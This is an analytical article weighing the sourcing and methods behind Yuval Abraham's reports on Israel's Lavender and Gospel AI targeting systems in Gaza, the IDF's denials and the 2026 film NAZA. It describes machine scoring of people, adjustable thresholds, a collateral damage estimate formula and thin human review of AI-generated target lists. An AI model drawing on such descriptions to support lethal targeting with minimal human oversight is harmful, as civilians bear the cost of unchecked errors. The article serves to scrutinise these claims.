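# Criticism of Yuval Abraham's sourcing and methods in the Lavender reporting

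## What the Lavender report claimed and what it rested on

Lavender is an Israeli military computer system that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. Abraham revealed it on 3 April 2024, six months into the war that followed the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, wrote that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as possible bombing targets, and that officers approved those targets with very little checking. His main evidence was the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

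The report has faced two objections. The first is that the officers are anonymous and their accounts hard to check. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, a Fortune newsletter published a day after the report, wrote that Fortune could not verify the accounts. The second comes from the IDF, which calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says that its analysts must examine every target independently.

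Abraham is a Jerusalem-based reporter and filmmaker who co-directed *No Other Land*, winner of the Academy Award for best documentary in 2025. Since 2019 he has written for two small sister publications, +972 Magazine in English and Local Call in Hebrew. A non-profit founded by Israeli and Palestinian journalists publishes +972 and, according to +972 Magazine's *Our Story*, has co-published Local Call with Just Vision since 2014. +972 had six full-time staff in 2025, according to *+972 and Local Call*, a profile by the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Neither Abraham nor his editors claim to be politically neutral. In a podcast interview, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he lists opposition to apartheid and rigorous fact-checking among the magazine's values.

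### The Gospel report of November 2023

Abraham had already reported on a related system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), in *'A mass assassination factory'*, which +972 Magazine published in November 2023. The Gospel is software that recommends targets for bombing, mainly buildings and structures. Abraham drew on conversations with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, as well as Palestinian testimony, casualty data and official statements. The title phrase came from a former intelligence officer, who also said that the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality".

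The army had been open about the Gospel. Its spokesperson announced on 2 November 2023 that the system helped to produce targets "at a fast pace". Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told the Israeli news site Ynet that an AI-assisted "machine" generated 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas the army had previously created 50 in some years. The public therefore knew about automated target production before it knew about Lavender.

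The same report explained the collateral damage estimate ("naza" in its Hebrew abbreviation), the number of civilians the army expects a strike to kill. Five sources told +972 Magazine that this number appears in the target file for a private home before any attack. A general directive then sets a ceiling. One of the sources said that under "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target whose file showed five or fewer expected civilian deaths.

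### From a name to a strike

The April report was about people instead of buildings. Abraham writes that before October 2023, the army bombed people in their homes with civilians around them only if they were senior commanders. Before such a strike, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address, and learn when he was home. After the October 7 attack, the army extended the category of "human target" to every member of the military wing, whatever his rank. B., whom Abraham describes as a senior officer, said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were. Because it had tens of thousands of people to identify, the army turned to Lavender.

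According to the officers, Lavender is a machine-learning program. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and the software found characteristics, or "features", that those people shared. It then looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every person a score from 1 to 100.

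Abraham's examples of such features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. They come from a pseudonymous 2021 book whose author Abraham identifies as the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. The book describes a machine of this type without naming Lavender. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) points out that the officers' accounts do not specify which kinds of data went into Lavender itself. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, objected that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He argued that a program that learns from civilians' communication patterns will give high scores to more civilians when the army runs it on the whole population.

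Anyone who scored above a chosen threshold counted as a suspected militant, so a lower threshold meant a longer list. B. told Abraham that on days when the army ran short of targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence personnel.

For junior militants, the sources said, the officer who then checked the target had only to confirm that the person was a man, and did not have to look at the intelligence behind the score. The military wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake by the software. This check could not catch mistakes involving civilian men. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind, and happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger and the software misidentified the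 new user as the militant.

Officers entered the approved names into tracking programs. One program, Where's Daddy?, tracked marked people and alerted a targeting officer when a man entered his family home. One source recalled adding about 1,200 names in a day on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. Three sources said that the army used only unguided "dumb" bombs on junior militants, to save more expensive ones. These bombs usually destroyed the whole house.

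Whether the strike could go ahead depended on two numbers, the estimate for the house and the ceiling in force at the time. In earlier wars intelligence staff had spent a good deal of time finding out who was in a building. After 7 October, according to the officers whom +972 quotes, software did most of this work. It took the number of pre-war residents, based on the size of the building and a list of names, and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled:

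*expected civilians = pre-war residents × (1 − share of the neighbourhood evacuated)*

A house with ten residents in a half-empty neighbourhood was thus counted as having five. Nobody watched the house to check, and one source recalled bombing a home without knowing that several families were hiding in it. These accounts qualify a claim in the November report, in which a source said the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home". The army may well have had a figure for every home, but according to the April testimony, many were guesses.

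Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. An officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved with his family to another house by the time the air force struck at 3 a.m. The officer said two other families with children were in the building that was bombed. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a home when the intended target was not there.

### Who gave which figure

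The best-known numbers in the report do not all have the same support.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender played a central role in the bombing | All six officers |
| Up to 37,000 people marked | Four of the six |
| About 90% accuracy in a sample | "The sources", number not given; B. repeats the figure |
| About 20 seconds per check | One officer |
| 15 or 20 civilians permitted for a junior militant | Two officers, one for each number |
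| Over 100 civilians permitted for a senior commander | Several, including B. on a strike he knew about |

The figure of 37,000 is the peak size of Lavender's list. B. said the total "changed all the time" with the definition of a Hamas operative, and Abraham does not say how many people on the list the army attacked. For comparison, The Guardian puts pre-war estimates of Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 members, though Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad.

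The accuracy figure comes from a manual check of several hundred randomly selected targets, after which, about two weeks into the war, the army approved sweeping use of the list. Abraham gives the result two different meanings. In one passage, the 90 percent refers to a person's "affiliation with Hamas". In another, he writes that the remaining 10 percent did not belong to the military wing at all. Hamas also ran ministries and a police force, so a checker who looked for affiliation could have counted a policeman as a correct result. In that case, more than 10 percent of those checked would have been outside the military wing. Even a 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean about 3,700 misidentified people. That estimate assumes that the rate stayed the same as the threshold moved, which is unlikely if lower thresholds brought in more civilians.

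The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of his own work. Abraham attributes it to B., whom he also quotes as saying of the software that "the machine did it coldly". The Guardian, which received the six accounts before publication, attributes the two remarks to two different officers. Only one witness gave the figure in either version, but the discrepancy shows how little readers can do to work out who said what. The 20 seconds cover only the check that the target was a man. B. said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of collateral damage.

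A. put the limit on civilian deaths at 20 for a junior militant, and B. put it at 15 in the first week. B. added that the limit later fell to five, which made it hard to attack a man whose whole family was home, and then rose again. The figures of 20 and 15 may therefore come from different weeks. Abraham says The New York Times later confirmed the figure of 20.

The evidence on senior commanders is broader and more specific. B. told +972 that he and his colleagues knew they would kill over 100 civilians in the strike of 2 December 2023 on a battalion commander in Shuja'iya, in the east of Gaza City. E. put the toll of strikes he took part in at "the high double-digits, if not low triple-digits". Another source said that the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October. That figure was a limit, not a count of the dead. A resident of the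 camp where Nofal died recalled that rescuers pulled out about 50 bodies on the first day of a five-day search.

The officers' dates are harder to reconcile than their numbers. E. said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for only a week or two at the start of the war, and stopped mainly to save munitions. But the army reportedly approved automatic use of the list about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that everyone on it was entered into the tracking programs a few weeks later, around the time Israeli ground forces entered Gaza. If E. is right, the bombing of junior militants on that scale ended at about the time the army approved automatic use of the list. The officers may have served in different places and seen different periods, but Abraham does not explain the discrepancy. In the podcast interview +972 Magazine published later, he said that for "many, many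 months" the only supervision of the list, apart from the limit on civilian deaths, was checking that the target was male. How long the army worked this way is one of the least settled points in the report.

### What readers could and could not see

Abraham told readers that all six officers had served during the current war and had been directly involved in using AI to select people for assassination. Elsewhere, his article says that A. and B. each served in a target operation room, that C. had used several of the automated programs, and that the army drafted B. and D. immediately after 7 October. Some officers defended parts of the system. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another officer defended the decision to spend no time verifying junior militants.

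Abraham withheld the officers' names, exact ranks and units. He identified five of them by letter, A. to E., and credited many other remarks to "one source" or "another source", so readers often cannot tell whether two consecutive quotations come from one person or two. He published no internal army document on Lavender's use in the war, so his accounts of the accuracy test, the order approving the list and the ceilings on civilian deaths rest on the officers' recollections. The law also requires Israeli publications to submit new information on security matters to a military censor before printing it, and, as +972 Magazine's deputy editor Ben Reiff explains, they may not disclose what the censor removed.

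Some of the evidence does not depend on the six officers. +972 and Local Call obtained footage and slides of a lecture that "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that the army ranks the results and sets a threshold. He said the system was first used in May 2021, and insisted that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence for the officers' account of scores and thresholds, but it cannot show how much checking took place after October 2023, because he gave it before the war.

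To describe the consequences, Abraham used United Nations figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half, belonged to 1,340 families. These figures are consistent with the mass bombing of homes, but they do not show why the army chose any particular home. When Abraham writes that thousands died "because of the AI program's decisions", he is combining these totals with the officers' description of the process. The officers could not have linked the deaths to the program themselves, because they told +972 that the army had dropped its usual post-strike assessments for junior militants marked with AI. They said they did not know how many civilians each strike had killed, or even whether the target was among the dead.

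## Testimony from unnamed officers: the objections and the defence

### Whether outsiders can check the witnesses

The Lavender report depends heavily on six unnamed officers. In a blog post, *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) used their accounts to argue that the army had turned a tool for sorting intelligence into a quick way of approving targets. Brian Cox, an academic and former US military lawyer, objected in the comments that unnamed sources may or may not be unbiased and well informed, and that a scholar should treat reporting based on them with extreme caution.

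Elliott answered that he had covered war crimes as a journalist, understood why such sources stay anonymous and trusted the outlets' methods. He added that many of the officers' claims matched the army's own. The claims do match, but mostly on the less disputed points. Both sides agree that Lavender compiles information on possible militants and that a person then reviews the result. They disagree about how careful that review was, so the overlap does little to corroborate the officers' account of it.

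In a second comment, Cox wrote that Elliott was accusing an army of war crimes on hearsay from people whose credibility he could not judge, and asked him to imagine a criminal conviction on such evidence. Elliott replied only that the two had no common ground on the remaining points. A newspaper does not need the proof that a criminal court needs, but Cox had identified a real limit, because nobody except Abraham and his editors could judge the six officers' credibility.

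Abraham gave a little more detail about the six officers in The New Yorker's *Inside Israel's Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), an interview published the same month. He said that the army had drafted all six after 7 October and that they worked in its intelligence directorate. One was more senior than the other five, who were "not extremely senior". Some remembered particular strikes, and even the names of relatives they had helped to kill. Abraham left those cases out because they would reveal who was speaking, and "they would go to prison". A date, an address or a victim's name would best allow an outsider to test a story, but would also lead the army to the witness.

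Another +972 Magazine story based on unnamed intelligence sources was partly confirmed after publication. *‘Legitimization Cell’* described a military intelligence unit that tried to link Gaza journalists to Hamas. Official security sources later confirmed that research teams existed and aimed to discredit journalists, though they claimed that these journalists belonged to Hamas and denied that the teams helped to choose individual targets. This partial confirmation makes it less likely that the magazine's intelligence sources are impostors, but it does not show whether the figures in the Lavender report are accurate.

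### What an intelligence officer can know

Another objection is that the officers are genuine but saw too little of the targeting process. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whom Elliott cites, call the use of tools like Lavender only "a very preliminary" part of targeting. In their account, legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine each recommendation in a "target room", and Mimran says they sometimes send one back.

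An officer who says that he checked only whether the target was a man is describing his own work. A lawyer's later review would not make his account false, but it would weaken the broader claim that hardly anyone checked the targets. Two of the six officers had served in target operation rooms, so they were probably closer to the decision than an analyst working only on names.

Abraham told The New Yorker that he did not know whether military or political leaders had decided to make every member of the armed wings a target. He also narrowed one of his best-known claims, saying that the rule that officers need only check the target's sex applied "in certain areas of the I.D.F." and that some junior officers found it so outrageous that they checked more. His later podcast remark, that for "many, many months" the list had almost no other supervision, was much broader. Six officers' accounts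 of the places where they served cannot establish what the whole army did.

Elliott made a rough estimate of how long lawyers could have spent on each target in the later stages of review. The army said it had struck 3,600 targets in about the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. Mimran thought the command running the war had at most about 50 lawyers assigned to it, and Elliott guessed that ten of them might be reviewing targets at any one time. If one lawyer reviewed each target, that would allow about 17 minutes per target. Cox objected that commanders can apply the law without a lawyer looking at every file, and he called the doubts about legal review conjecture. The estimate also covers all targets, including sites the army may have approved before the war. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that a careful later review corrected whatever the first check had missed.

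### Why they talked

On a conference panel in April 2025, reported by GIJN, Abraham said he finds sources by telephoning people. "I'm not threatening, they just talk," he said. Some are whistleblowers who joined up in horror at the Hamas attack, came to believe they were taking part in atrocities, and want other Israelis to know. Others "don't see what's wrong with what they did". He told The New Yorker that conscription helps him because Israeli intelligence takes in many people who are critical of the work while they do it. American and British agencies rely more on career staff with strong loyalty to the system.

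People who agree to talk to a known critic of the army are not a representative sample of it. Abraham told The New Yorker that most of the Lavender officers spoke to him because they knew his views and had criticisms of their own. He described two groups of sources a year later, but he was talking about his sources in general, so this does not show how the six Lavender officers divided. Some of the six defended parts of the system, and their evidence is harder to dismiss as a grudge. An officer who thinks a 20-second check was reasonable has no obvious motive to invent one, though he may still exaggerate if he is proud of his access.

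The sources' self-selection matters more for some claims than for others. Abraham told the GIJN panel that his work is about "the protocol itself", meaning the rules handed down from above, more than the conduct of individual soldiers. If the army issued an order, one officer who received it can report it accurately, even if his politics are unusual. But a few officers who chose to speak cannot show how many units followed the order, or for how long.

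Naming the witnesses would not remove this problem. Some soldiers gave their names in *Breaking Ranks*, another film of soldiers' testimony from Gaza, but a critic quoted in Arab News' *The IDF whistleblower testimonies appearing to confirm claims of Israeli war crimes* still complained that the film's testimonies were hand-picked and could not show a systemic problem. The filmmaker replied that he had never tried to represent the entire military.

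Abraham is open about his politics. In *‘NAZA’* (2026), a +972 Magazine essay introducing their film, he and his co-director Rachel Szor call the mass killing of civilians in Gaza "a premeditated, calculated, and intentional act". Such a conviction can influence whom a reporter calls, what he asks and which answers he keeps, but it does not show that he misquoted anyone.

Abraham has said little in public about how he compares one account with another. He and Szor told Screen Daily that they had checked all the allegations in the film "multiple times with multiple individuals". Readers of the Lavender report cannot see that much checking for every figure, because some of the best-known figures came from a single officer.

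### Two publications, one set of witnesses

The Guardian's parallel story gave the Lavender report far more reach but did not independently confirm it. Both stories rest on the same six officers, and, as Meyer pointed out at the time, +972 had shared their accounts with the newspaper. Elliott writes of what "the newspapers' intelligence sources" allege, which could suggest to a reader that two teams had found separate witnesses.

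The Guardian's decision to publish has some value, since its editors put their own reputation behind the accounts. But if one of the officers was mistaken, the mistake would appear in both publications, so the Guardian's story is not independent corroboration.

### What the censor's approval means

The Lavender report went through Israel's military censor. Abraham told The New Yorker that his editors handled the exchanges with the censor, and that it "allowed us to publish quite a lot". Editors who disagree with a cut can bring in lawyers.

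The censor's approval shows that a military authority saw the article before publication and had the power to stop it. The censor often uses that power. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, told GIJN that it blocked 613 articles outright in 2023 and interfered with more than 2,700, and that both figures more than doubled in 2024. But approval does not mean that the army vouched for the story, because the censor checks for secrets rather than errors and could pass a false claim that reveals nothing secret.

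Censorship may also explain some of the gaps in the evidence, but readers cannot tell which ones. The censor could have cut details that supported or qualified the officers' accounts. Rapoport adds that journalists censor themselves by avoiding some subjects because they expect they could never publish the results.

### NAZA and its 24 witnesses

The argument about Abraham's sources resumed on 10 September 2026, when *NAZA* premiered at the Venice Film Festival. In the 80-minute film, produced by The Guardian and JW Films, 24 Israeli soldiers and officers speak from Tel Aviv rooftops at night about their part in the war. The synopsis in La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026) says they "designed and operated" the systems behind the killing. Abraham and Szor are more cautious in +972 Magazine, where they say most were intelligence officers.

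The film opens with a notice that the filmmakers have digitally altered the speakers' faces and voices. Paul Lewis, The Guardian's head of investigations, told Screen Daily that he could not explain the methods without putting the speakers at risk, but that "these are real people".

The film's twenty-four witnesses may include some of the six Lavender officers. The interviews took place over three years, and +972 Magazine says that some of the testimony went almost immediately into articles there, in Local Call and in The Guardian. Nobody outside the production can tell how many officers are in both groups, so the two cannot simply be added together.

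The day after the premiere, the IDF said that no one could verify the speakers' identities, "including whether they served in the IDF", and that some of their claims went well beyond what junior soldiers could know. The Guardian's first defence was little more than an assertion. Europa Press' *'The Guardian', coproductor de 'NAZA', critica la "respuesta autoritaria" de Israel* (2026) reports that the newspaper said the testimonies were true and the attacks came from people who had not seen the film.

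By then the army was also investigating a possible leak. Yehoshua (2026), in *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks*, reported that the review centred on Unit 8200 and that officers had asked the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, for help. This does not contradict the statement of 11 September, because the army could investigate without knowing that a leak had occurred. But it suggests that commanders took seriously the possibility that the speakers were real intelligence soldiers.

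Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) recounts a scene in which a disguised man says staff could select a building on an on-screen map and see how many people a strike might harm. He then says there was "approval for 500". The army replied that it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike with an expected toll anywhere near that number, and that the filmmakers "couldn't possibly verify this claim".

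The army is in a position to know, and its denial is clear, but the reply, as Ynet reports it, cites no records. For now the public has one unidentified man's word against that of the institution he accuses, which is not enough support for so serious a claim.

On 1 October the army published a longer rebuttal, which focused less on who the speakers were than on what they could have seen. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes the army as saying that the speakers "usually refer to only limited, initial stages" and that in various cases they "raise speculation and assumptions". i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) gives the example of an interviewee who might remember an early estimate of the civilians near a target without knowing what precautions followed. Shapiro (2026), in *NAZA used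 Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*, reports that the army also complained that the film leaves out many of the planners, legal advisers and commanders who handle the later stages.

The point about early estimates is fair, because a strike that seems certain to an analyst to kill a family may change or never happen. However, the army lacked strong evidence about the film. It had no copy, and i24NEWS reports that it relied on press coverage, the filmmakers' remarks and the account of a representative who attended a screening.

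The Guardian's answer came the same day and was much more substantial than its first. Comunidade Cultura e Arte's *Equipa do filme “NAZA” ouviu mais de 100 fontes sobre as operações* (2026), a report from the Portuguese news agency Lusa, summarises it. The newspaper said it was false to present the 24 as junior officers from the early stages, because they included people from intelligence, operations and final authorisation. It said the joint team had interviewed more than 100 sources over three years, including senior officers directly involved in authorising strikes, and had also used leaked classified documents and checked specific strikes in detail.

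If that is accurate, the army's general description of the witnesses is wrong. But the reply, as Comunidade Cultura e Arte reports it, does not show how many of the 24 took part in final authorisation, or which claims the documents support. The 100 sources were for a three-year investigation, so they cannot be counted as 100 witnesses to any one event.

### Two later critics, and a question the army never received

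HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media advocacy group, also criticised the lack of published evidence a week later. In *The Real “NAZA”*, O'Donoghue (2026) asks why a newspaper with so many sources and documents has shown the public so little of them. Her best example concerns the International Criminal Court. In the film, Abraham asks an intelligence operative whether he knows of cases that complainants withdrew because of operations he took part in. The man answers "Definitely," but according to O'Donoghue, the film does not identify any such case, complainant, date or court record.

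This criticism is sound whatever one thinks of the group making it. Courts keep records, so if complainants withdrew a case, it should be possible to name it, unless doing so would expose the witness. Without a named case, viewers cannot test the man's answer, though it may still be true.

Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, an opinion article in The Jewish Chronicle, accuses Abraham more broadly of a "recurring pattern" in which a kernel of truth is distorted for emotional effect. His first example is Abraham's remark that intelligence officers hear babies crying in a house and "still order another strike". Zlochin writes that intelligence officers do not order strikes but supply information to planners and commanders, under the supervision of around 100 military lawyers. He cites Yair Miron, a reserve lieutenant colonel who took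 part in strike discussions during the war and later published a rebuttal under his own name.

Zlochin is probably right about the word "order". Abraham and Szor instead wrote in +972 Magazine that an officer heard families going about their lives and then "gave the clearance to bomb them". Clearance might mean the final decision, or only an intelligence officer's confirmation that the target was at home. Abraham sometimes speaks more loosely in interviews than his evidence allows, as with the supervision of the Lavender list. This is a reason to prefer his written reports to his interviews, but it does not show that the reports are distorted.

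Zlochin also notes that The Guardian's own coverage had presented the speakers mainly as intelligence personnel. The newspaper's reply is consistent with this, since "most" of them can be intelligence officers while others approved strikes, but it depends on what may be a small minority of the 24. His suspicion that the filmmakers chose the title because it sounds like "Nazi" and "Gaza" is weaker, because "Naza" is the army's own term and the directors say they took it to criticise the way Israel describes civilian deaths.

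The Guardian's detailed reply came before both articles, and neither the newspaper nor the filmmakers appear to have answered either critic directly.

The army and O'Donoghue also both complain that the filmmakers never put their allegations to the army before release. Secrecy was part of the reason. The producer Jim Wilson told Screen Daily that the team wanted the film to stay unknown until it had finished disguising the speakers. The fear of interference was reasonable too, since Yehoshua reports efforts to prevent the Venice screening. But the festival announced the film on 24 August, 17 days before the premiere. The team could have sent the army questions without handing over a copy or identifying anyone, so the danger to the sources does not excuse this failing. The army might only have issued its denial earlier, but viewers would have heard it alongside the claim about 500 deaths,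 and the filmmakers could have tested one against the other.

### Protection and its price

The case for hiding the speakers' identities grew stronger after the premiere. Eyal Zamir, the army's chief of staff, told its top lawyer to examine legal measures against those involved in the film, according to Yehoshua. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu accused the directors of inciting antisemitic hatred, Europa Press reports. Miki Zohar, the culture minister, was among the politicians who proposed revoking the directors' Israeli citizenship, according to Comunidade Cultura e Arte. Abraham told The New Yorker that a right-wing mob had come to his parents' house after he criticised Israeli policy at the Berlin film festival in February 2024, and that his parents had to leave.

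These threats were only a minister's proposal and an inquiry, but they were aimed at two well-known directors backed by an international newspaper. A conscript or reservist who has disclosed military secrets has far less protection, so it is hard to see how Abraham could have obtained this testimony if he had insisted on naming his sources.

Anonymity also protects people from answering for what they say they did. Abraham and Szor acknowledge in +972 Magazine that they have shielded men and women who, by their own accounts, took part in horrific crimes. They also chose not to dwell on the speakers' motives, to keep attention on the victims. That may be right for the film, but it leaves viewers without information they would normally use to decide whom to believe.

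The Guardian could remove some of the doubt created by anonymity without naming anyone. It could say how many of its witnesses approved strikes, how many support each major claim, and whether any were also sources for the Lavender report. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a claim made in a 2024 article and again in a 2026 film comes from two people or one.

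## The army's statements and the dispute over what the machine decided

The officers' anonymity would matter less if the army's own account agreed with theirs. The two accounts do overlap, but the overlap is hard to see because people on both sides run four claims together:

- Software scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants.
- Officers adopted the software's results with little checking.
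- AI chose the targets by itself.
- AI explains the number of people killed.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, officers could have carefully reviewed a machine-scored list, or approved a hand-compiled list with little scrutiny.

### The headline and the article

Abraham's article ran under the headline "The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza". Anyone who read only the headline would think the machine chose the targets, and might also blame it for the deaths. The more carefully worded subheading describes the army as marking the suspects, using an AI system "with little human oversight", and presents the "permissive policy for casualties" as a separate matter.

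Abraham's article is mostly about Lavender's scoring and how poorly officers checked it. He writes that they treated its output "as if it were a human decision" and often served only as a "rubber stamp". By that account, a person still had to approve the output, even if the check was poor. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that a strike also had to pass the collateral damage check.

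Abraham is not consistent, though. He also writes of "kill lists", the machine's "choices" and deaths "because of the AI program's decisions". These phrases suggest that the software made the final decision, which his witnesses do not say. Critics who say the reporting exaggerates the software's autonomy are right about the headline and some of the prose, but their criticism does not answer the charge of poor checking.

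Abraham says the software played a large part in the death toll, alongside human decisions such as bombing junior militants in their homes. Other outlets emphasize the technology. UPI (2024) quotes a Washington Post analysis suggesting that Lavender "may explain the scale of destruction".

### What the army denied in April 2024

The army replied on the evening of 3 April, according to The Washington Times (2024). Its statement, printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), begins by calling some of the claims "baseless in fact" and blaming others on a "flawed understanding" of the army's directives and of the law. The army does not specify which claims belong to which group.

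In the one sentence of its statement that deals with scoring, the IDF flatly denies having any AI that "identifies terrorist operatives" or "tries to predict" who is one. If that is true, the officers' description of Lavender is fundamentally wrong.

The army is less direct about checking. It says that "according to IDF directives", analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definition. This contradicts Abraham's sources on what the rules required, but the army does not say what officers did in practice or how long they took. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, noted in her survey of the expert debate, the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), that by June the army had still not specifically said how much time it spent reviewing targets.

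The army also calls Lavender "simply a database" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Abraham had described it as a list of suspects whom officers then confirmed too easily, not as a list of confirmed operatives. The army was therefore rebutting the idea that AI chose targets by itself, which is closer to the article's headline than to its text.

Nadav Shoshani, an army spokesman, repeated the point on 7 April. UPI found his distinction unclear, because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, and a database of supposed members is in effect a list of potential targets. That objection is fair but incomplete, because a human check separates potential targets from actual ones. The army said least about that check.

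The army rejected only the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes", which is about intention. It did not discuss whether software had contributed to the number of deaths.

### A narrower denial

The IDF (2024) published a longer explanation that June, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, and last updated it on 19 October 2026. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that connects information about members of armed groups. The army agrees that the database has some role in deciding who is a militant, since it writes that Lavender "complements existing processes" for identifying militants and telling them apart from civilians. It says that analysts may not rely on a person's inclusion in the database alone, and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target they identify.

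There, the army rejects the allegation that AI systems "autonomously select strike targets" as "completely false". The current version does not repeat the April denial that the army has any system that tries to predict who is a terrorist.

The army's October 2026 response to *NAZA* also emphasizes rules. Ben Kimon lists seven points, including that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike" and that Lavender "assists intelligence analysts". Three of the seven describe what "binding IDF directives" say. According to i24NEWS, the army also denied that AI had autonomously generated tens of thousands of human targets that were then struck. That denial could be accurate even if Lavender had produced every name, as long as a person approved each one or the army did not attack them all.

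| Claim | Abraham's report | Army, April 2024 | Army's seven points, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scored people | Yes | Denied | Not addressed |
| Officers barely checked | Yes | Cites rules that require checks | Says authorised officers identify targets, but not how carefully |
| AI chose targets by itself | Implied in the headline, not supported by the witnesses | Denied | Denied |
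| AI explains the death toll | In part | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The army has most consistently denied the claim for which Abraham has the least evidence. It has explicitly denied scoring only in the sentence from April 2024, and its own officers' earlier remarks make that denial hard to accept.

### The army's earlier descriptions of its systems

Before the Lavender report, Israeli officers had spoken proudly of their AI. *Algorithmic targeting* (2025), by the Belgian peace research group GRIP, quotes a senior intelligence officer who called AI "a key component and power multiplier" in the fighting of May 2021. Officials told The Japan Times (July 2023) that the army used an AI recommendation system to select targets for air strikes and that human operators vetted each target.

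In November 2023, the army said its aim for the Gospel was a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's before any strike. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, noted in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* that the army did not explain what happened when the two disagreed. This description is good evidence that the army used software to recommend targets, but the Gospel recommends buildings and other objects. The army could therefore run it and still truthfully deny having a program that identifies people.

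*The Human-Machine Team*, the 2021 book by a commander of Unit 8200, does concern people. The newsletter article *Lavender, "The Gospel", and the Scale of AI War* (Alex, 2024) repeats a passage in which the commander complains of a "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in approving them. The passage shows that a senior officer wanted to speed up approval as well as the search for targets. However, the book proposes a similar machine, so it cannot show what the army later built or how officers used it.

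The strongest evidence is the 2023 lecture by Unit 8200's Col. Yoav, which Israeli media covered at the time, more than a year before the public dispute over Lavender. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him describing the system for finding militants as one that "we have built and are operating today". He said it did in seconds work that had once taken weeks and hundreds of investigators.

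The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* describes two steps besides the ranking and thresholds. The unit first identifies a known group's close contacts, and it later uses intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. The Unit 8200 commander said the new methods helped produce 200 targets in the fighting of May 2021.

In Ynet's slightly different account of the lecture, the system picked out the leaders of rocket units from "a large pool of known militants", which would be closer to sorting a database than to finding new suspects. But the steps in The Jerusalem Post's version begin with known people and move outwards to their contacts, and the army would have little need for a threshold if it already knew that everyone on the list was a militant.

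*Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI* (Davies and McKernan, 2024), a Guardian article published on 12 April 2024, contrasted footage of the lecture with the army's statement. In the footage, Yoav talks of using "data science magic powder" to help find Hamas targets. None of the three Israeli reports names the tool, although Israel Defense lists the Gospel as a separate, earlier system. The lecture is therefore evidence against the army's general claim to have no such program, but it isn't direct proof of how Lavender works.

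The army could reconcile the two by saying that it had retired Yoav's tool before April 2024, or that "identifies" refers only to a final human finding. The second explanation would not account for the words "tries to predict". Calling Lavender a database does not settle the matter either, because a database can store a score that another program has calculated. Elliott reads the army's description in a similar way, suggesting that people define the attributes of a Hamas member and software then fills a "layer" with those who fit. The officers' account of scoring is more believable than the army's denial.

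### Who starts the search

Specialists who defend the army's process and those who criticise it mostly agree that Lavender is a decision-support system. Scharf and Bazzy, in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (2026), and Klonowska both call it that. Klonowska explains that software in an autonomous system controls the machine's behaviour, whereas decision-support software controls how information reaches the user. She adds that engineers can easily link or repurpose such programs, which blurs the boundary in practice.

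In *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war at West Point, makes the most detailed case that the reporting overstated the machine's role. He argues that neither system "picks targets", and that Lavender does even less than the Gospel because it does not make suggestions. In his example, an analyst who already suspects a man after an intercepted phone call uses Lavender to retrieve all the information the army holds on him. A more senior intelligence officer then vets the analyst's conclusion, and other staff decide whether and how to attack.

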